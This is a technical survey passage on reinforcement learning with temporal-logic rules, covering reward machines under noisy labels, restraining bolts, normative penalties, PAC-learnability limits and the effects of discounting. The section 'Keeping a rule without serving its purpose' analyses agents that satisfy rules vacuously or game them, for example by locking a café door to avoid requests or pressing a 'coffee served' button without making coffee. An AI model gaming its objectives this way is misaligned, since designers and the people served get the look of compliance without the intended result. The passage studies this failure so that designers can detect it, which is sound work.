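Keeping probabilities has its own weakness, because the update treats every reading as new evidence. If the agent stays in the same cell and keeps getting the same reading, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, although it has learned nothing new. Parac and colleagues found that this had little effect in their experiments. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats the problem as one of partial observability. One method it tests is to train a recurrent network to estimate the machine's state from the full history, but Parac and colleagues point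 out that this needs correct labels during training.

Small errors also add up over an episode. When all the sensors were noisy, agents that learned their own reward machine did better than agents with a correct handwritten one. At each step, the handwritten machine assigned a little more probability to its terminal states, and the episode ended once that probability reached one half, sometimes before the agent had delivered anything. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly.

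Agents still have difficulty learning long sequences. With sensors that were right 80% of the time, they learned to visit up to three places in order, but performance began to fall at four places and dropped sharply at five. If each of five detections is right with probability 0.8, all five are right only about a third of the time, so the agent sees few examples without errors from which to infer the order.

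### Using progress to guide exploration

HER needs goals that the agent can vary, such as the coordinates of a bay. Progress through the formula can also guide exploration, but simple measures of it can mislead the agent. Shaping based only on the automaton can reward an agent for failing, as it did when the agent broke a decoration in the coffee task. Cloete and colleagues warn that an untrained agent can therefore get an immediate reward for crashing.

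In *Live LTL Progress Tracking*, Brindise, Langbort and Ornik (2026) propose a more detailed record of progress, which could be used to reward new behaviour. They split the formula into its parts and mark each part at every step as true, false or open, where "open" means that the algorithm has not yet determined whether the part is true or false. For an agent that must collect two keys, the formula F a ∧ F b has five parts: the whole formula, F a, F b, a and b. Once the agent has key A, F a is true from the start of the trace, but F b and the whole formula are still open.

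A common alternative is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step into what remains to be done. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) notes that progression is quick to compute, and Pannacci and colleagues use it to tell their agent what to do next. But progression doesn't record how the agent got to its current point. Once the agent has both keys, nothing remains to be done, whichever key it got first. The record that Brindise and colleagues keep still shows the order.

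They suggest rewarding the agent only when its record differs from the records of behaviour it has already learned. An agent that always fetches key A first would then have a reason to try key B first. They give the algorithm and prove that its marks are correct, but have not yet trained an agent with it. In the worst case, the computing time grows with the square of the episode's length and doubles with each extra level of nesting in the formula.

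As written, the reward rule is too easy to satisfy. It compares complete records, including the time, so picking up the same key one step later would count as new behaviour. Brindise and colleagues also define a shorter "signature" that merges repeated marks and so ignores exact timing. Comparing signatures would fix this problem, but an agent in the coffee corridor could still step into and out of the coffee cell repeatedly, and each visit would lengthen the signature and earn another reward for novelty.

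## Rules imposed on an agent that has its own reward

In the cases so far, the formula specified the task. Many agents already have a task, and someone else wants them to follow certain rules while doing it. *Reinforcement Learning for LTLf/LDLf Goals* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) proposes imposing these rules from outside with a *restraining bolt*, named after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. The agent keeps its own sensors, reward and learning algorithm. The bolt has different sensors, a list of LTLf or LDLf rules and a reward for each rule. *Restraining Bolts for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes the two sides as independent parties, an agent and an authority.

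### What the agent is told

The agent is a decision process with states S, actions A and its own reward R(s, a, s′). The bolt is a set of possible labels together with pairs (φ₁, r₁), …, (φₘ, rₘ), where each φᵢ is a rule and rᵢ is its reward. At every step, the world produces a state s for the agent and a label ℓ for the bolt. Nobody has to specify how the states and labels are related.

The bolt runs one automaton for each rule. After each step, it sends the agent the automaton states q₁, …, qₘ and adds rᵢ to the agent's reward for every rule that the trace so far satisfies. The agent never receives the labels and does not need the formulas. The problem is to find a policy that depends only on the history of agent states and automaton states and maximises the expected discounted sum of both kinds of reward.

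The main theorem states that ordinary reinforcement learning on the combined states (q₁, …, qₘ, s) solves this problem, so the agent needs neither the labels nor the full history. The proof begins with a larger process whose states also contain the current label, where the product construction of Brafman and colleagues applies. It then removes the label, using the equation

P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, ℓ, a) = P(q′, s′, ℓ′ | q, s, a)

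where q stands for all the automaton states together. The equation means that the current label does not help to predict the next step once we know q, s and a. De Giacomo and colleagues justify it by pointing out that q and ℓ′ determine q′. That is correct, but s′ and ℓ′ could still depend on ℓ, so the equation is really an extra assumption.

Suppose a rule forbids a robot to enter the office during a meeting, and only the bolt can detect meetings. The automaton stays in the state "no violation" whether or not there is a meeting. But a meeting now makes a meeting at the next step likely, so how much the robot can expect to lose by entering depends on whether there is a meeting now. A robot that sees only its position and "no violation" can at best learn the average loss from entering.

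Adding the formula F(m ∧ last), where m stands for "meeting", with a reward of 0 would solve this. Its automaton has two states, which show whether the latest label contains m. However, the robot would then learn whether there is a meeting, which is information the bolt was supposed to keep separate.

### Bricks, coloured cells and a cocktail party

De Giacomo and colleagues tested the bolt in simulation with Sarsa, an algorithm similar to Q-learning that learns from the action the agent actually takes next. They also gave the agents extra reward for progress through the automaton.

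| Environment | What the agent observes | What the bolt observes | Rule | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, a game of breaking bricks with a ball | position of the paddle, position and direction of the ball | which bricks remain | clear the columns from left to right | 5 minutes if the agent can also shoot, 1 hour if it can only move |
| Sapientino, a children's game with a robot on a 5 × 7 grid | position and heading | colour of the current cell, whether the robot has just beeped | visit two or all three cells of each colour, with the colours in a fixed order | 3 minutes for two cells, 1 hour for three with a robot that has to turn |
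| Cocktail party | position of the robot, locations of people, drinks and snacks | each person's identity, age and items received | serve everyone one drink and one snack, but no alcohol to minors | 3 minutes |

Without the bolt, the Breakout agent clears the bricks in any order, the Sapientino robot only learns to move around, and the party robot learns to bring one item to anyone. With the bolt, all three learned policies that followed the rules. The researchers chose each time limit so that the agent would always learn such a policy, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliable it is. They also reused the Sapientino agent for ten tasks in a Minecraft-like world and report that it learned several of them, but they give no figures.

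Breakout does not satisfy the theorem's assumption, because the ball's next direction depends on whether a brick is in its way, and the automaton records only how many columns are clear. The agent still learned to follow the rule, but the theorem does not guarantee that its policy was optimal.

In the party simulation, two guests sat at fixed places, so the robot could learn not to bring alcohol to a particular table, even with no information about age. If the guests swapped seats, the same policy would serve alcohol to the minor, and the automaton would change state only after the mistake.

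### A rule with a price

A restraining bolt adds its own reward to the agent's, so the agent may still earn more by breaking a rule than by keeping it. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel through a restricted zone and 6 for taking a longer route around it. The bolt imposes the rule "never enter the zone" and gives a bonus at the end if the robot has kept it. If the bonus is less than 4, the robot still earns more by going through the zone.

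| Delivery rewards | Bonus | Total for the shortcut | Total for the longer route | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 3 | 10 | 9 | shortcut |
| 10 and 6 | 5 | 10 | 11 | longer route |
| 20 and 12 | 5 | 20 | 17 | shortcut |

In the last row, the robot's owner has doubled the reward for deliveries. The robot goes back to breaking the rule even though the authority has changed nothing.

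The bonus must be much larger when a violation is uncertain. If the shortcut leads through the zone only one time in ten, its expected total with a bonus of 5 is 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5, compared with 11 for the longer route. The longer route is better only if the bonus exceeds 40.

De Giacomo and colleagues state that they do not guarantee that the agent will obey the bolt's rules, either during training or afterwards. The rules can require anything, including things the agent cannot do. Proving that a trained agent obeys a rule would require a model of how its actions affect the facts in the rule, and the bolt is designed to work without one.

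A hard constraint removes the forbidden action instead of penalizing it. *Pure-past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses formulas about the past to decide which actions the agent may take at each step. If the formula rules out the shortcut, the robot takes the longer route no matter how much reward the shortcut would give. As with the restraining bolt, the constraint can use different features from the agent's. Varricchione and colleagues prove that the agent can still learn any optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* takes the same approach.

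A bolt only has to detect a violation after it happens, but the designer of a mask has to know in advance which actions could cause one. For the shortcut that crosses the zone one time in ten, the designer must either forbid it completely or accept the risk. The safety formulas in the pole-balancing case cancel all later reward after a violation, but this is still a penalty, because the action remains available.

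### Paying an agent to wait

Many rules are conditional and have the form G(β → α), which means that α must hold whenever β does. As with the earlier coffee-on-request formula, a bolt that gives reward at every step also gives it before such a rule applies. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) reports experiments in which agents got stuck in cycles because longer episodes brought more of this reward.

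They illustrate the problem with a merchant who collects resources and sells them at a market. Each resource earns 50 when collected and 100 when unloaded at the market. A rule worth r per step forbids taking wood from trees. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, under attack by bandits, and has three options:

- fight, then bring only ore to the market
- fight, then bring both ore and wood
- stay and keep trying to escape, until it reaches its damage limit after 15 attempts and loses 50

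With γ = 0.9, Neufeld and colleagues calculate that obeying is better than taking the wood only if r is above 103.1, and better than staying only if r is below 60.0. No value of r satisfies both conditions.

The first figure is too high for an ordinary restraining bolt. After the merchant takes wood, the "always" rule stays false, so the merchant loses r at that step and at each of the next five, but the calculation subtracts r only once. With all six losses included, r only needs to be above 22.0. But the merchant can waste a single step under attack and then continue to the market, which increases its return whenever r is above 21.6. So there is still no suitable r, but the margin is narrow, and a slightly different map could have one.

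The *normative restraining bolt* solves this by penalizing the agent for breaking a rule and giving no reward for keeping it, so the agent no longer gains anything by waiting. The formula becomes F(β ∧ ¬α), "at some point β is true and α is not", with a negative reward. The automaton resets after each violation, so the agent receives one penalty per violation.

This version also handles exceptions. One rule allows the merchant to take wood only if it has none. Taking wood always brings a penalty of 100, but taking it when the merchant has none also brings a reward of 100. The merchant took wood once and then left the remaining trees alone.

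Separate penalties also help with rules about what to do after breaking another rule. Suppose the merchant should stay out of dangerous areas (d), but should unload its goods (u) if bandits attack it there (b). As a single formula, this is

G ¬d ∧ G((d ∧ b) → u)

The second half adds nothing, because it is true whenever the first half is. Once the merchant enters a dangerous area, the whole formula is false whatever the merchant does next, so the merchant has no incentive to unload. Neufeld and colleagues instead used a penalty of 5 for being in a dangerous area and 120 for not unloading during an attack. When they forced the merchant through one dangerous area, it unloaded its goods there and then avoided a second one.

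### Choosing penalties when rules conflict

The researchers found those penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) shows how to calculate them from a ranking of the rules. Each rule has its own Q-function. An algorithm finds the policies that are best for some combination of penalties, and linear programming then finds the smallest penalties that make the agent follow the ranking. The paper proves that, with these penalties, an optimal policy minimises the discounted number of violations of the most important rule, then of the next, and so on.

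In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid dangerous areas, although every route to the market passed through one. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for being late and 57.5 for danger. The less important rule needed the larger penalty, probably because the merchant already earned money at the market, but the more profitable route led through a second dangerous area. With these penalties, the merchant crossed the first area and avoided the second. When it had only the rule about danger, it circled near its home until time ran out.

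The calculation took about two and a half hours for two rules on this small map, and it would be infeasible for Pac-Man. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore searched for good penalties instead. For each set of rules, they trained agents with each of 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000 and scored the results.

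They also gave up strict rankings of the rules. If a self-driving car's absolute priority is to avoid collisions, its best policy is to stay in the garage, because every trip involves some risk. Their scoring method therefore allows slightly more violations of an important rule if this prevents many violations of a less important one.

In Pac-Man, the agent eats food pellets in a maze with two ghosts. After it eats a special pellet, it can also eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" rule forbids eating ghosts. The "hungry" rule, which has priority, requires the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The table shows averages over 20 trained agents, with 10,000 games each.

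| Rules | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that broke "hungry" | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| vegan | DQN | 0.009 | no such rule | 93% | 869 |
| hungry | PPO | not reported | 6% | 83% | 1,441 |
| both | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| both | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |

With only the vegan rule, agents almost never ate a ghost. PPO did better than DQN, averaging 0.005 ghosts per game. Two existing methods that plan with an abstract model of the game averaged 0.06 and 0.19. With both rules, which conflict, PPO found a sensible compromise and ate about one ghost per game. When the agents had to learn from images, training failed for the conflicting rules. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this failure to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty.

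### Keeping a rule without serving its purpose

The agents in the last row of the table appear to have failed to learn, but they also kept the rules in an unintended way. They broke "hungry" in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. In at least half of the games they broke neither rule, which is possible only if they ate no ghost and never reached 100 points, the deadline in the "hungry" rule. Some agents may have lost early, and others may have avoided scoring.

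A conditional rule is *vacuously* true if its condition never occurs. The coffee-on-request rule, G(r → F c), is a conditional rule for a robot in a café. Each step of work reduces the robot's reward by 1, and each unanswered request brings a penalty of 10. Serving a customer takes three steps, and four customers are on their way.

| Behaviour | Cost of work | Penalties | Total cost | G(r → F c) |
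|---|---|---|---|---|
| serve all four | 12 | 0 | 12 | true |
| ignore all four | 0 | 40 | 40 | false |
| lock the door before they arrive | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |

Using penalties instead of rewards removes the robot's incentive to wait, but not its incentive to prevent requests. A larger penalty doesn't help, because a robot that locks the door never incurs it. Rewarding each served request would give the robot a reason to keep the door open, but also to provoke requests that nobody needs. A rule against locking the door would leave other ways to prevent requests, such as disconnecting the button customers use to order.

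A formula can also be vacuously true by mistake. The part of the Sapientino formula that De Giacomo and colleagues print is meant to make the robot visit two different cells of the first colour. It requires, among other things, that for at least one of the three cells, *every* visit is followed by a visit to another cell of that colour. A cell that the robot never visits satisfies this automatically, so the printed formula is true after a single visit and one further step without a beep. It should require that *some* visit is followed by a visit to another cell of that colour. The robot's final score of 14 counted two cells for each of seven colours, so the code probably used a different version of the formula.

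A rule can also leave out a condition that its author took for granted. The party rule covers age and alcohol but not allergies, so a robot that serves peanuts to a guest with a nut allergy still follows the rule. The agent's own reward determines what it does where the rule leaves a choice open. If peanuts are the closest snack, the robot earns a higher discounted reward for serving them because it delivers them sooner. To correct this, the author needs a new formula and new labels, since none of the bolt's facts records allergies.

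Finally, a label can appear without the event it names. Suppose the fact c, "coffee served", becomes true when someone presses a button on the counter. The robot can hand over a cup and let the customer press the button, or it can press the button itself without making any coffee. Both episodes can produce the trace {r}, {c}. Every LTLf or LDLf formula has the same truth value on identical traces, so rewording the rule cannot distinguish the two episodes. That requires another source of information, such as a sensor that detects a full cup.

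Separate sensors do not prevent this, because the robot can learn that pressing the button avoids the penalty even though it cannot see the label c. Labels can also be wrong by accident. Neufeld and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that the agent then receives undeserved penalties or escapes deserved ones.

### Checking the rules before training

Formal rules still have an important advantage over a reward function hidden in code, because people can examine them before any agent acts on them. They can read a short formula and test it on a few invented traces. For G(r → F c), three are enough to reveal the problem in the café:

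| Trace | Value | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| {r}, {c} | true | the rule accepts good service |
| {r}, ∅ | false | the rule rejects an unanswered request |
| ∅, ∅ | true | the rule also accepts an episode without requests |

After seeing the last trace, the author can ask why there might be no requests and whether the robot could be the cause. After training, the author can also count the episodes that satisfy F r ∧ G(r → F c), which is true only if someone made a request and every request got coffee. If G(r → F c) is true in nearly all episodes but the longer formula is true in very few, the robot is mostly satisfying the rule vacuously.

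Software can check whether several rules contradict each other by running their automata together. If no reachable combination of states is accepting for all of them, no trace can satisfy all the rules. For "vegan" and "hungry", this check finds no contradiction, because a game in which the agent eats no ghosts and never reaches 100 points satisfies both. Adding the requirement that the score reaches 100 at some point makes the rules contradictory. Running these two checks before any agent had played a game would have shown that an agent can obey both rules only by never reaching 100 points.

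Such a check covers only the logic of the rules, not whether the agent is physically able to follow them. It also cannot detect the robot that presses the button, because the rule should accept traces like {r}, {c}.

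## Tasks with no deadline: what can be learned and what discounting distorts

Once an agent can observe its task automaton, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy, but only in the limit. For a formula without a fixed deadline, no finite number of training steps guarantees that the policy is probably close to optimal, unless the designer already knows something about the environment's probabilities. Discounting makes such a guarantee possible, but it can change which policy is optimal.

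### How many steps are enough

For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ the user picks, a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) algorithm takes N steps in the environment, restarting at any point, and then outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy must satisfy the formula with a probability within ε of the best achievable. For example, if ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the best policy succeeds in 80% of episodes, each training run must have at least a 95% chance of producing a policy that succeeds in at least 70%.

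N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent does not know them.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is *finitary*, meaning that for some number H, the first H labels always determine whether the formula is true. The formula c ∧ X c is finitary with H = 2. F c and G ¬w are not finitary, because even after a million steps, an agent that has found no coffee may still find some, and an agent that has stayed off wet floors may still step on one.

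In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that no PAC algorithm can learn every "always" formula. Their proof relies on one formula that no such algorithm can learn. Yang and colleagues construct a counterexample for every non-finitary formula, so rewording a task doesn't help unless the new wording includes a deadline.

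### Two levers and a very small probability

The core of the proof is a pair of environments, pictured here as two halls with two levers each. Each time the robot pulls one lever, it opens the office with probability p. Each pull of the other lever locks the robot in a storeroom for good, also with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The halls differ only in which lever is which, and the robot's goal is F o.

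A robot that always pulls the correct lever reaches the office with probability 1, however small p is, while one that always pulls the wrong lever never reaches it. For any policy, the success probabilities in the two halls add up to 1, so if ε is below one half, no policy can be within ε of the best in both halls.

Until a lever has worked, the robot's experience is the same in both halls, and the algorithm can only guess. The probability that no lever has worked after N steps is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. A guess is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the halls, so the algorithm's failure probability there is at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. For this to be at most δ, we need

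N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, the minimum number of steps is:

| p | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

For any N the designer chooses, some p is small enough that the robot will probably never see a lever work. If N is a million and p is one in a billion, its chance of ever seeing one work is about 0.1%.

To extend this to other formulas, Yang and colleagues look for a repeating trace whose verdict can always be reversed. For F c, the trace is an endless run of empty labels, and one coffee would make the formula true. For G ¬w, it is an endless run of dry floor, and one wet step would make the formula false. They label the halls so that this trace continues while nothing happens. One lever then reverses the verdict with probability p, and the other makes it permanent. Every non-finitary formula has such a trace,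 so the same lower bound applies to all of them.

They also tested 15 combinations of reward scheme and learning algorithm on an environment like the two halls and on a grid with traps. As they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001 in the first environment, the algorithms needed more and more steps to have a 90% chance of finding a nearly optimal policy.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and an ordinary office is unlikely to contain a lever that works once in a billion pulls. But an agent cannot rule one out from its own experience, because a lever that almost never works produces the same data as one that never works.

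### A finite trace can still be arbitrarily long

LTLf's use of finite traces does not avoid the problem, because finite traces have no maximum length. In the halls, every successful episode ends when the robot reaches the office, so its trace is finite, but the wait can have any finite length.

Yang and colleagues state their theorem for infinite traces, so the claim about LTLf is an inference from two statements in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026). The paper states that LTLf goals are reachability goals, meaning that the agent has to reach one of a set of target states. In the product MDP, these are the pairs whose automaton state is accepting. The paper also states that PAC learning of reachability goals is impossible when the transition probabilities are completely unknown.

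A deadline helps only if it is measured from the start of the episode. The earlier formula F(c ∧ (o ∨ X o ∨ X X o)) requires the agent to reach the office within two steps of getting coffee, but the agent can get coffee at any time, so the formula is not finitary.

A fixed horizon removes the difficulty. Yang and colleagues point out that finite-trace formulas become finitary once every episode has the same fixed length H. Suppose the robot in the hall has 100 pulls per episode and ε is 0.1. If p is below 0.001, even the best policy succeeds in fewer than 10% of episodes, so every policy is within ε of the best. If p is at least 0.001, 1,609 pulls during training are enough for δ = 0.1. The chance that neither lever has worked by then is at most 20%, and a guess is right half the time, so the robot chooses the wrong lever with probability at most 10%. With 1,000 pulls per episode, the same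 reasoning gives 16,094 training pulls.

This also shows that a PAC guarantee can mean very little. When p is tiny, even the best policy hardly ever succeeds, so a policy that always pulls the wrong lever counts as nearly optimal.

For finitary formulas in general, Yang and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of steps. One term in the bound grows as H³ and another as H⁴, so a deadline ten times as long multiplies them by 1,000 and 10,000. The bound also grows with the size of the automaton.

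A deadline also adds to what the agent must observe. An agent with two steps left may have to take a risky shortcut that would be foolish with fifty left, so the state has to include the remaining time. In the five-cell corridor with a limit of 100 steps, this turns the ten pairs of cell and automaton state in which the task is unfinished into as many as 1,000 combinations.

### Scores that depend little on the distant future

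*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) extends the positive half of the theorem from formulas to rules that give each infinite trace a bounded score. Such a rule is *uniformly continuous* if, for every ε, there is a horizon H such that any two traces with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Every uniformly continuous rule is PAC-learnable.

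F c, scored as 1 or 0, fails this condition because two traces can agree for a million steps before one reaches the coffee. Discounted reward meets the condition because rewards of at most 1 per step add up to at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) after the first H steps. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 66 is worth less than 0.01 in total.

The proof cuts each episode off at step H, treats the whole history as the state and applies a known algorithm for tasks with a fixed horizon. This shows that a finite number of steps is enough, but the number can be enormous. The corridor has ten cell-action pairs, so there could be up to 10⁶⁶ histories of 66 steps. The 2023 definition of PAC learning also no longer requires N to grow only polynomially.

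If a program can approximate the score to any precision, the rule is uniformly continuous and another program can compute H. From this, Yang and colleagues prove that discounted reward machines are PAC-learnable. The condition is sufficient for learning but not necessary. Their counterexample is a rule that gives 0 to one particular infinite trace, whose events are separated by ever longer gaps, and 1 to every other trace. A memoryless policy in a finite environment has zero probability of producing that trace, so learning is trivial even though the rule is not continuous.

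An agent can therefore learn a discounted version of F o with a guarantee, but no such guarantee is possible for F o itself, so the two goals must differ in some environments.

### The reliable route and the quick one

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office and can take either of two routes. The reliable route succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot arrives on step 20. The quick route succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot arrives on step 5. With γ = 0.9, the reliable route has an expected discounted reward of 0.9 × 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.12, and the quick route has one of 0.6 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.39. Q-learning therefore converges to the quick route, even though it fails four times as often.

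The agent has correctly learned to maximise discounted return, which combines the chance of success with the time it takes. This may be what the designer wants if the coffee gets cold on the way. But F o sets no requirement on speed, and a designer who wrote it to make the robot reach the office as reliably as possible gets a different policy from the one they wanted.

Alur and colleagues (2021) prove that no choice of rewards avoids this for every set of transition probabilities. The following example is similar in structure to theirs. A robot can go through a door, which leads to the office at once with probability 0.99 and otherwise locks it out for good. Or it can take a lift, which has a 0.001 chance of reaching the office at each step after the robot enters. The lift is the better choice for F o, since it eventually arrives with probability 1. With γ = 0.9, however, the door is worth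 0.99 and the lift about 0.009.

Raising γ or changing the rewards does not solve the problem. For any reward machine and any γ below 1, the proof shows that some probabilities make the wait so long that the discounted reward favours the less reliable option. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the whole history, so a larger reward machine does not help.

Most people would probably take the door and accept a 1% risk to save a thousand steps. Maximising the probability of success is also an extreme goal, because it means accepting any delay for even the smallest gain in reliability.

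### Remedies and their costs

The table shows how several objectives rank the two routes.

| Objective | Reliable route | Quick route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.39 | quick |
| discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.58 | reliable |
| no discounting, limit of 20 steps | 0.90 | 0.60 | reliable |
| no discounting, limit of 10 steps | 0 | 0.60 | quick |
| discounting only on rewarded steps | 0.90 | 0.60 | reliable |
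| discounted LTL, λ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.39 | quick |

**With no discounting and a fixed horizon**, the return equals the probability of satisfying the formula within that horizon. The designer has to choose a horizon long enough for the reliable route, but each increase slows learning. With γ = 1 and no horizon, every action in the corridor has value 1, because the agent can still complete the errand whatever it does next. An agent that picks any action with the highest value can therefore wander forever.

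**A discount factor γ close to 1** makes the reliable route the better of the two if γ is above about 0.973. For the door and the lift, γ has to exceed about 0.99999. The threshold depends on the transition probabilities, so a designer who does not know them cannot tell whether a given γ is high enough. A higher γ also gives distant rewards more weight. The number of steps after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than 0.01 grows from 66 at γ = 0.9 to 917 at γ = 0.99 and about 1.6 million at γ = 0.99999.

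**Discounting only on progress.** *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors. On each step when the automaton is in an accepting state, the agent earns 1 − γ₁ and later rewards are discounted by γ₁. On every other step it earns nothing and later rewards are discounted by γ₂, which is closer to 1. If the agent reaches the office and the automaton then stays in an accepting state, the discounted rewards add up to 1, multiplied by γ₂ for each step of the journey. A related scheme sets γ₂ to 1, which gives the values in the table.

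Bozkurt and colleagues state that maximising this reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues explain that this holds only when the discount factors are high enough, and the threshold again depends on the unknown probabilities, so the result is consistent with the impossibility theorem. Yang and colleagues (2023) prove that the objective is PAC-learnable for any fixed pair of factors below 1, but no fixed pair matches the original formula in every environment. With γ₂ = 1, waiting does not reduce the reward, so the agent has no incentive to finish sooner.

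Researchers are still studying how to learn from discounted rewards when goals are defined over infinite traces. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) combines a flexible discounting scheme with counterfactual experience.

**Long-run average reward.** Alur and colleagues show that a reward machine can exactly express a reachability goal when the agent maximises its average reward over an endless run. The machine gives a reward of 0 at each step before the agent reaches the target and 1 afterwards. The average is 1 for every successful run, however late the success, so the expected average is the probability of success. However, small errors in estimated probabilities can completely change which policy looks best, and the PAC guarantee is lost. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) studies average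 rewards for a class of infinite-trace goals that includes LTL.

### Putting the discount into the formula

Discounted LTL makes the preference for speed part of the specification. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) attaches a discount factor λ below 1 to each temporal operator. If p first becomes true at position n, counting from 0, then F p is worth λⁿ. If p first becomes false at position n, then G p is worth 1 − λⁿ, so a later failure is worth more. "Not" and "and" work as in the graded logic of the pole-balancing case.

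F o with λ = 0.9 gives the two routes the same values as discounted reward does, so using the logic does not correct the choice between them. The logic's advantage is that a reader can see the preference in the formula. Different operators can also have different factors, so a designer can make one part of a task urgent and put almost no time pressure on another.

Discounting can give a positive value to a contradictory specification. In LTLf, G p ∧ F ¬p is a contradiction, which a check before training would catch. In discounted LTL with λ = 0.99, an agent can get a value of about 0.5 for the same formula by keeping p true for 69 steps and then making p false.

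Alur and colleagues prove that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable, but acting optimally can require unlimited memory when a formula uses several discount factors. In their example, an agent waits in a starting state for a random time, then enters a room where p₁ is true and decides when to leave for a final state where p₂ is true. The formula rewards a long stay that begins early, with factors λ₁ for the start and λ₂ for the length. It also rewards reaching p₂ soon, with factor λ₂. The value is the smaller of these two rewards. With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, the best stay is 7 steps after a wait of 1 step, 13 after a wait of 10 and 23 after a wait of 20. The best stay depends on the wait, which has no upper limit, so no finite automaton can record everything the agent needs.

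If all operators share the same discount factor λ, a finite reward machine is enough, and its discounted reward equals the formula's value. For F p, the machine gives 1 − λ at every step from the first step n where p holds, which adds up to λⁿ. For "φ or ψ", it runs the machines for both parts and stores how far one is ahead of the other. Future rewards are limited, so at some point the part that is behind can no longer catch up, and the machine drops it. An agent can then learn with the methods used for the office grid world.

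### Finding the best policy without knowing it

Some algorithms keep the original goal and add an assumption about the environment. If we know that every possible event in the robot's hall has a probability of at least 0.01, then 459 pulls of a lever with no effect are enough to be 99% sure that the lever does nothing. Other approaches assume a limit on how long it takes to reach the target. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies one such assumption, based on expected conditional distance, to games. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal bounds for a kind of infinite-trace goal when the agent can sample transitions from a generative model.

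Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm does not need to know the smallest transition probability, because it guesses a lower bound at each stage. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has probability at least 2⁻ᵏ, sets both ε and δ to 2⁻ᵏ, and gathers enough experience to meet these targets if the assumption is true. It treats any group of states in which the agent could circulate forever as one state, which prevents the endless wandering that can occur without discounting.

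The guess eventually falls below the true smallest probability, and from then on each stage has a PAC guarantee. There are only finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, so the gap in value between the best policy and the next best one is positive. Once ε also falls below this gap, any policy within ε of the best is optimal. The failure probabilities 2⁻ᵏ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage the algorithm outputs only optimal policies.

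This does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem, because the agent cannot tell when it has reached that stage. The worst-case bound on the gap is also tiny, at 2⁻⁵⁰ for an environment with five states, two actions and only coin-flip probabilities.

Palasamudram and colleagues tested a modified version on nine standard benchmarks, with ten runs each. Policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On a benchmark about philosophers who share forks, the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent had an optimal policy long before the bounds could confirm that it was good. The early success is encouraging, but at stage 2 the algorithm still assumes that no transition has a probability below one quarter. Some benchmarks may also have been easy. On one, even the best policy never reaches the target, so every policy is optimal.
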